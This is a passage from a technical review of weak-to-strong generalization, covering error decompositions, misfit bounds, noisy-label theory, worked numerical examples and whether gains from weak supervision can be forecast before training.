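These steps treat predictions on the training examples as if they were predictions on new data, and the supervisor as if it had trained on the student's examples. To justify this, Xue and colleagues assume that each model's features split into two parts. The main part has nearly the same covariances and correlations with the label in each sample as in the whole population. The remainder has little variance in any direction and is almost unrelated between examples. This remainder may help a head memorise its training labels, but it has almost no effect on new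 predictions beyond acting like the extra penalty γ. Under these assumptions, the formula's error goes to zero as the samples grow.

If the penalty is small and the main features are well behaved, the errors also add up as in Pythagoras' theorem:

student error ≈ ceiling error + prediction gap

Substituting this into the definition gives

performance gap recovered ≈ 1 − prediction gap / (supervisor error − ceiling error)

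A transferability score for each model could estimate the two errors in the denominator. But the prediction gap depends on both models' features together, so scoring each model separately cannot provide it.

### From an error of 0.4 to 0.16

Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a label y drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1. The student has a feature equal to y. The supervisor has only a noisy version,

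√0.6 · y + √0.4 · ζ

where ζ is independent noise with variance 1. Both models also have a very large number of weak, random features.

The supervisor's best head multiplies its noisy feature by √0.6, so it predicts 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Understating the label by 0.4y contributes 0.16 to its error and the noise contributes 0.24, for a total of 0.40.

The student's useful feature contains y but not the noise ζ. It therefore learns to predict 0.6y from the supervisor's labels, which underestimates y as the labels do but omits their noise. The student's error is 0.16, and since the ceiling's error is close to zero, it recovers 60% of the gap.

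The student does this even though it fits the supervisor's labels almost perfectly on the training examples, including the noise. It memorises the noise using the random features, which have almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. A low training loss on weak labels is therefore not a sign that the student will repeat the supervisor's errors.

The size of the gain also depends on how we measure performance. If the task were only to predict whether y is positive, the supervisor would be right 78% of the time and the student almost always, because 0.6y has the same sign as y. The student would then recover nearly the whole gap instead of 60%.

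### Encoders A and B as supervisor and student

Each of the two encoders with four inputs can also supply labels for the other. The following values use no penalty and are measured only on the four training inputs, so the formulas hold exactly.

| | B teaches A | A teaches B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error | 0.360 | 0.078 |
| Student error | 0.123 | 0.370 |
| Ceiling error | 0.078 | 0.360 |
| Prediction gap | 0.045 | 0.010 |
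| Mean squared disagreement between student and supervisor | 0.079 | 0.114 |
| Norm of P_s(I − P_w) | 0.35 | 0.35 |

When B is the teacher, its labels for the four inputs are 1.12, 0.16, −1.12 and −0.16. The labels for inputs 2 and 4 are much too close to zero. A's useful feature varies less within each class, so A cannot reproduce such uneven labels. Its best fit is 0.93, 0.51, −0.93 and −0.51, which is closer to the true labels than B's labels are. A recovers 84% of the gap.

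When A supervises B, the labels are good, but B's features again make the predictions uneven. B's error is 0.370, almost five times A's. The prediction gap is still the smaller of the two, because B does nearly as well as it could have done with true labels. A student can therefore have a small prediction gap and a high error.

The formula for the performance gap recovered gives 103% here because both differences in the ratio are negative. The ratio makes sense only if the ceiling is better than the supervisor.

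The last row of the table, the norm of P_s(I − P_w), can be computed without labels. It is the greatest length that P_s(I − P_w)y can have when y has length 1. Xue and colleagues use it because, apart from a small error, the prediction gap is at most the square of this norm times the average squared label. Here that limit is 0.35² = 0.12 in both directions, even though A gains from B's labels and B loses from A's.

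The norm also stays the same when the task changes but the inputs do not. If the labels were +1, −1, +1 and −1, the second feature of either encoder would match them perfectly. The prediction gap would be zero, but the norm would still be 0.35. The norm can help compare supervisors for one student, but we cannot use it to tell which of several labellings of the same inputs will produce the largest gain.

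A penalty can make the student worse than its supervisor. With β = 1 for both models, B's error as a supervisor is 0.37, and A's error as its student is 0.47. The penalty halves A's useful weight, and A is learning from labels that B had already shrunk. The prediction gap is only 0.02, but the ceiling's error is 0.31, so the errors no longer add up as in Pythagoras' theorem. Anyone applying the formula for the gap recovered should therefore check that the penalty is small relative to the variance of the useful features.

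### Disagreement with the supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the gain to the mean squared disagreement between the trained student and its supervisor, which they call misfit. If the student's ceiling is perfect, then

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

so the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit.

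The proof is geometric. Training on weak labels selects the function closest to the supervisor's predictions among all those the student can express by changing its head. If this set of functions is convex (it contains every average of two of its members) and includes the true function, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances. With linear heads the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the gain equals the misfit. In the Gaussian example, the supervisor and student differ on new data by the noise term, so the misfit is 0.24 and the error falls by 0.24. The misfit has to be measured on new examples because it would be close to zero on the training examples.

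The result depends heavily on the ceiling being perfect. When B teaches A, the misfit is 0.079 but the gain is 0.237. When A teaches B, the misfit is 0.114 and the student's error rises by 0.291. Charikar and colleagues saw a similar reversal when their better models taught their worse ones, with the misfit matching the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain. They also prove a version for imperfect ceilings, but it adds an error term that is proportional to the square root of the ceiling's error and can exceed the gain.

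A user must know that the student has the better features before treating disagreement as a sign of improvement. A transferability score could provide that information. Measuring disagreement also requires training the student, although with frozen features this takes only one linear regression.

Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing among several supervisors by picking the one with the lowest value of supervisor error minus misfit. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, this rule picked the supervisor that produced the best of eight students. The students' errors were all higher than this value, which is possible because the ceiling was imperfect. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the theory to classification and measures misfit by KL divergence. Its guarantee applies to students that average the outputs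 of several logistic-regression heads, which is not how people usually fine-tune.

### Errors that come from noisy labels

In the two-encoder example, the supervisor makes mistakes because its features cannot express the label. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies supervisors whose features are good enough but which learned from a few noisy labels. Errors from such training could explain why students also beat supervisors on easy tasks.

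Their theory again uses linear heads on fixed features. Each model's features vary in only a limited number of directions, its intrinsic dimension: d_w for the supervisor and d_s for the student. The correlation dimension d_sw measures how many of these directions the models share. It is the sum of the squared cosines between every supervisor direction and every student direction. If the supervisor trains on n noisy labels and the student on N weak ones, the part of the error due to noise is proportional to

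- d_w/n for the supervisor
- d_sw/n + (d_s/N) · (d_w − d_sw)/n for the student

The student learns all of the supervisor's noise in the directions they share. Noise in the supervisor's other directions acts like random label noise and averages out as N grows.

Suppose d_w is 50, d_s is 20, n is 1,000 and N is 2,000. The supervisor's value is 0.050. If the models share 5 directions, the student's value is 0.0055, about a ninth of the supervisor's. If they share 20, the student's value is 0.0203.

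In an example from Dong and colleagues, a student recognises a car's make by its logo and a supervisor by its shape. If noisy labels taught the supervisor something false about shapes, its errors are unlikely to follow any pattern in the logos, so the student cannot easily learn them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly attributes the gain to the complementary knowledge of supervisor and student.

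This is compatible with Xue and colleagues' result that the prediction gap shrinks when the supervisor's features cover more of the student's, because the two results concern different mismatches. If the label depends on features that only the student has, the mismatch is harmful because the supervisor's labels cannot show the student how to use them. A mismatch helps when the supervisor's errors depend on features the student lacks, because the student cannot copy those errors. The best supervisor would share every feature that matters for the task, and its errors would depend on features the student lacks. The overall similarity of two models mixes these effects, so it could be associated with either larger or smaller gains.

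The theory by Dong and colleagues assumes that both models can represent the task with an error well below the label noise. It therefore explains little about the case most relevant to human oversight, in which the supervisor is not capable enough for the task.

### When the student's features change

All of these formulas treat the features as fixed, but Burns and colleagues mostly used full fine-tuning. They found that training on weak labels can improve the features. On a subset of their language tasks, a linear probe trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy on the original features. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a new probe trained on true labels reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels.

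*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses how such a change could happen in two-layer networks that learn to predict a reward. The reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction in the input. The paper assumes that the student's pretraining has identified a small subspace containing the right direction for each task, but not the direction itself. The weak supervisor has specialised in one task and has nearly learned that task's direction.

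The student generates inputs that lie mostly in the relevant subspace and trains step by step on a transformed version of the supervisor's outputs. Awano and Suzuki prove that a fixed share of the student's neurons for this task will align with the right direction after about s^1.5 examples, where s is the dimension of the subspace. With s = 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, regardless of the full input's dimension. The supervisor's labels help the student find the right direction within what it already knows, which Awano and Suzuki call feature elicitation.

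The theorem guarantees alignment only to within an error that includes the supervisor's own, so it does not show that the student becomes better than its supervisor at the task. It does show that the student learns quickly and keeps its features for other tasks, as long as those tasks have enough neurons. In the same model, ordinary fine-tuning damages these features if their directions resemble the target's. But ordinary fine-tuning also draws inputs from all directions and leaves out the transformation, so the weak labels may not be what protects the features.

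Awano and Suzuki tested the theory only on synthetic data, and it assumes that the student's neurons are already sorted by task. The theory may explain how features improve under weak supervision, but it gives no quantity to compute from a real pretrained model to predict the gain.

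## Whether weak-to-strong gains can be forecast before training

A forecast of weak-to-strong gains could help researchers decide which supervisor should label the data, which student to train on those labels, and which tasks will show large gains with a given pair of models. A forecast that works for one decision may fail for another. The strong ceiling is the same for every supervisor when the student and task are fixed, and the labels are the same for every student when the supervisor and task are fixed. Both the ceiling and the accuracy of the labels change between tasks, so comparing tasks is probably the hardest problem.

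### Choosing a supervisor

Xue and colleagues tested whether the norm of P_s(I − P_w) can rank supervisors. The norm needs no labels, and a high value means the student's features can express a lot that the supervisor's cannot. In each experiment, they kept the student fixed, varied the supervisor, and compared the norm with the student's error after weak-to-strong training.

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Training |
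|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a transformer for molecules | 150 small transformers of three widths, with 1 to 50 rounds of pretraining | Three physical properties of molecules | New head only |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into vectors | 22 other models of this kind | Two sets of moral judgements | New head only |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Full fine-tuning |

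Supervisors with a lower norm tended to produce students with lower errors in all three experiments, with high Spearman rank correlations. The norm also reflected differences between supervisors that model size did not. Some of the narrowest molecular transformers were better supervisors than others twice as wide, probably because they had more pretraining.

The experiment with Qwen-7B is the most relevant to language models but also the least clean. Full fine-tuning leaves no fixed features, so Xue and colleagues joined the pretrained model's activations from all layers into one long vector and kept the coordinates with the most variance. Using only the last layer worked less well. They then tried up to 98 combinations of variance threshold and penalties on each dataset and reported the best result. A user could not do this before training, because choosing the best combination requires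 knowing the students' errors. But even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6 on each dataset. Unrelated rankings of 28 models would produce a correlation that high less than one time in a thousand, so tuning cannot explain the whole result.

A more serious problem is that Xue and colleagues compared the norm with measures of model size but not with the supervisor's accuracy. A user can usually measure this accuracy, because training the supervisor already required true labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong positive correlation between supervisors' performance and their students' performance. The norm may therefore be an indirect measure of how good the supervisor is.

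A low student error also doesn't imply a large gain. In the earlier example with Qwen-14B as the student, the better supervisor produced the better student but the smaller gain, so a score that correctly predicted the students' errors would have ranked the gains in the wrong order.

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that unlabelled data alone cannot determine which supervisor is better. In their example, u, z and v are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. Supervisor 1 predicts 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 predicts −2u + z − v. The student's features contain u and z but not v, so its linear head learns each supervisor's predictions without the v term. The true label is either ½u + v or its negative. The table gives the mean squared errors.

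| True label | Supervisor 1 | Its student | Gain | Supervisor 2 | Its student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |

The inputs, weak labels and trained students are identical in both rows. A method that uses only these cannot tell the rows apart, so in at least one row it gets the sign of a gain wrong at least half the time. The supervisors are unrealistically bad (always predicting 0 would give an error of 1.25), and a few true labels would be enough to tell which supervisor is better. But the proof means that the norm's success with real models depends on regularities in those models and tasks. For example, supervisors with richer features might tend to be better at most tasks.

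A supervisor's accuracy doesn't perfectly predict its value to the student either, because the student can ignore errors that its features cannot express. In Li and Cai's synthetic data, the rank correlation between accuracy and value was 0.70 when the supervisor's errors had no particular direction, but only 0.34 when they were structured.

### Choosing a student

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared students that differed in their amount of pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were models with about a billion weights. The two tasks were to predict which of two answers people find more helpful and which is more harmless. The earliest checkpoints did worse than their supervisors, but accuracy rose with further pretraining and then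 levelled off.

For the first 50 checkpoints, Yao and colleagues compared the student's accuracy with the accuracy of a linear probe trained on true labels, and with the model's evaluation loss. R² is the share of variance explained. The Spearman values for loss are negative because a lower loss is better.

| Student and task | R², probe | R², loss | Spearman, probe | Spearman, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
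| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.49 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the probe is substantially more predictive than the loss. This is true for Pythia, but on each OLMo task the loss was the better predictor by one of the two measures.

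One reason to doubt that the probe forecasts weak-to-strong training in particular is that the student was itself a linear head on frozen features. Apart from training details, it differed from the probe only in learning from weak labels. The probe's accuracy is therefore close to the strong ceiling, and the result mainly shows that checkpoints with a higher ceiling make better students.

The other reason is that both accuracies rise with pretraining. Any two quantities that start low, rise and then level off will correlate, and the first 50 checkpoints include most of the rise. Pythia's result on harmlessness fits this explanation, because its R² is much higher than its Spearman correlation would suggest. This can happen when a group of very poor early checkpoints accounts for much of the fit. A stricter test would compare the probe with the number of training steps as a predictor, or use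 only checkpoints from after the accuracies level off.

Full fine-tuning would probably weaken the relationship because it lets a student change poor features, as in Yang and Park's city models. Since every student has the same supervisor, a probe that predicts a student's accuracy also predicts its gain over the supervisor in percentage points. But the probe may still rank students incorrectly by the share of the performance gap they recover.

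### Comparing tasks

Direct tests across tasks are scarce. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* comes closest, with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, all in the form of two-way choices. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion weights and the students 7 to 9 billion. Before weak-to-strong training, the researchers measured how similar each supervisor's answers were to the student's:

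similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were independent. Computing it requires true labels for a validation set.

The less similar the student and its supervisor were, the more the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Similarity varied much more between tasks than between pairs of models on the same task, so this correlation is mostly evidence about tasks and is little help in choosing a supervisor.

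Burns and colleagues measured gain from the supervisor's accuracy, but the researchers measured it from the student's own accuracy with only a new classification head trained. On average, the student started at 75.1%, the supervisor had 79.2%, and the trained student reached 82.5%. More than half of the 7.4-point gain only brought the student level with its supervisor. The remaining 3.3 points closed about 46% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling of 86.3%.

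This definition makes a strong correlation easier to get. A student that starts near chance gives answers almost unrelated to its supervisor's, so their similarity is close to zero, and it also has the most to gain from learning the task at all. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which explains about 12% of the remaining variance. They report this as statistically significant, but the 180 runs cover only 15 tasks. If each task counted as a single observation, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.74 to 0.22.

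The researchers also dropped several weaker supervisors because some students got worse after training on their labels. That was reasonable for studying where gains come from, but it removed the failures that are most important to forecast.

In the published averages, the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right on about 10% of test questions, and the reverse was true on about 3%. The trained student got about 72% of the first group right and about 42% of the second. A large gain over the supervisor therefore requires many questions that only the student can answer, and a student that doesn't copy the supervisor's mistakes on them, so a forecast across tasks has to estimate both.

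### Why the forecast needs true labels

A score that uses no labels, such as the norm of P_s(I − P_w), cannot compare tasks that share the same inputs, because its value is the same for all of them. The supervisor's labels differ between tasks and need no extra annotation, but an ordinary transferability score computed from them would measure how well the student can fit those labels, including their errors. With the two example encoders, the best linear head on the student explains 88% of the variance in the weak labels whether B teaches A or A teaches B. Yet as the student, A recovers 84% of the gap, while B ends up with almost five times its supervisor's error. A low score would be just as ambiguous, because it could mean either that the student cannot express the supervisor's errors or that it cannot express the task.

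A small set of true labels can resolve this. Let g be the supervisor's predictions, s the student's and y the true labels. For squared error,

supervisor error − student error = mean of g² − mean of s² − 2 × mean of y(g − s)

This is equivalent to a formula that Li and Cai give for linear students. The first two terms can be computed from predictions on unlabelled inputs, so true labels are needed for only one average. With labels of +1 and −1, the standard error of the estimate from n labelled examples is at most 2√(misfit/n), where misfit is the mean squared disagreement between student and supervisor.

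Suppose the four inputs of the example represented a large population, and a user had 100 true labels with which to estimate the gain. When B teaches A, the gain is 0.24 and the standard error of the estimate is at most 0.06. When A teaches B, the gain is −0.29 and the standard error is at most 0.07. The estimate would almost certainly have the right sign in both cases.

Judging many supervisors at once can take more labels. In simulations, Li and Cai counted the labels needed for a 90% chance of getting the sign of every gain right. If the unknown part of the gain was the same for all supervisors, about 100 labels were enough for 2 to 256 supervisors. If these parts were unrelated, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

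The formula still requires a trained student. Training one on frozen features is quick, so a user can try it before full fine-tuning, though fine-tuning may give a different result. Small gains in accuracy are also harder to detect than the gains in the example. At an accuracy of 80%, 100 labels give a standard error of 4 points, larger than the average gain of 3.3 points in the 15-task study.

Labels from other tasks may help too. Lang and colleagues trained a classifier on one set of science questions to predict whether a strong model can answer a question correctly. The classifier carried over to some degree to questions on reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. Averaging its predictions over a new task's questions would estimate the share that the student can already answer correctly, without labels for that task. But this would not show whether the supervisor can answer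 the same questions.

### When the supervisor works on unfamiliar data

Jeon and colleagues found many cases in which weak-to-strong training fails. They trained a supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label corrupted versions of other photographs, with a different type of corruption in each test. The student was trained on these labels and tested on images with the same corruption. It did worse than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 corruption types, but better on uncorrupted images.

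Several of the forecasts discussed here could miss these failures. The matrix P_w describes what a head on the supervisor's features would predict if it were trained on the same kind of inputs as the student. The supervisor's actual head was trained on clean images, so its errors on corrupted images can be much larger than P_w implies. A forecast based on the gap between supervisor and ceiling could rank the worst cases highest, because corruption that harms the supervisor more than the ceiling leaves more room for improvement.

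A user needs some true labels from the data that the supervisor will label, because measuring its accuracy on familiar data is not enough either. On several other datasets, Jeon and colleagues trained 20 supervisors with different random seeds, and the supervisors' accuracies varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no such labels. It combines the predictions of several supervisors and learns how to weight them while training the student's head, starting with examples on which all the supervisors agree. In most cases, the most accurate supervisor received the largest weight. Li and Cai's proof rules out a guarantee that this will always work, and the weights are learned only during training, so they can't be used to decide whether to train.

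### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether a score fixed in advance can pick out the tasks with large gains. An experiment to settle this would train one supervisor and one student on many tasks. Fifteen tasks would be too few, because if a score had a true correlation of 0.5 with the gain, the 95% interval would typically run from about −0.02 to 0.81. With 100 tasks, it would run from about 0.34 to 0.63.

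The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. Some tasks should share inputs, to test label-free scores on the case they cannot handle. Others should have supervisors trained on different data, as in the ImageNet test. The results should keep tasks on which the student gets worse. All tasks should have the same number of classes, because class counts alone can produce high correlations between tasks. They should also have the same number of weakly labelled examples, because the amount of data can itself affect the gain. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows why for linear models, where a student with few examples cannot reproduce its supervisor exactly.

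The researchers would then proceed in this order:

1. Choose each score's settings, such as the layer and the penalty, on separate tasks.
2. Give every method the same small set of true labels for each test task, perhaps 100, and record its forecasts before any weak-to-strong training.
3. Train the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model with several random seeds.
4. Report the gain in points beside the performance gap recovered, and leave out the ratio for tasks whose gap is below a limit set beforehand.

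Researchers should test whether the scores predict the gain better than the supervisor's accuracy, the student's few-shot accuracy, or the difference between the two. A student that already beats its supervisor after seeing a few examples is an obvious candidate for a large gain, and checking this takes little compute. The supervisor's accuracy used in the forecast should come from different questions than those used to measure the gain. Otherwise, a chance error that lowers the supervisor's measured accuracy also tends to raise the measured gain, which makes forecasts based on that accuracy look better than they are.

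Correlation should not be the only test of success, for the same reason that Kendall's tau is not enough when choosing models. A user might have the budget to train on only ten of the 100 tasks. For each method, the researchers could compare the average gain on its ten highest-ranked tasks with the average on the ten tasks that gained most. A transferability score would be worth computing if its top ten tasks gained clearly more than those chosen by a simple regression on supervisor accuracy and few-shot accuracy.
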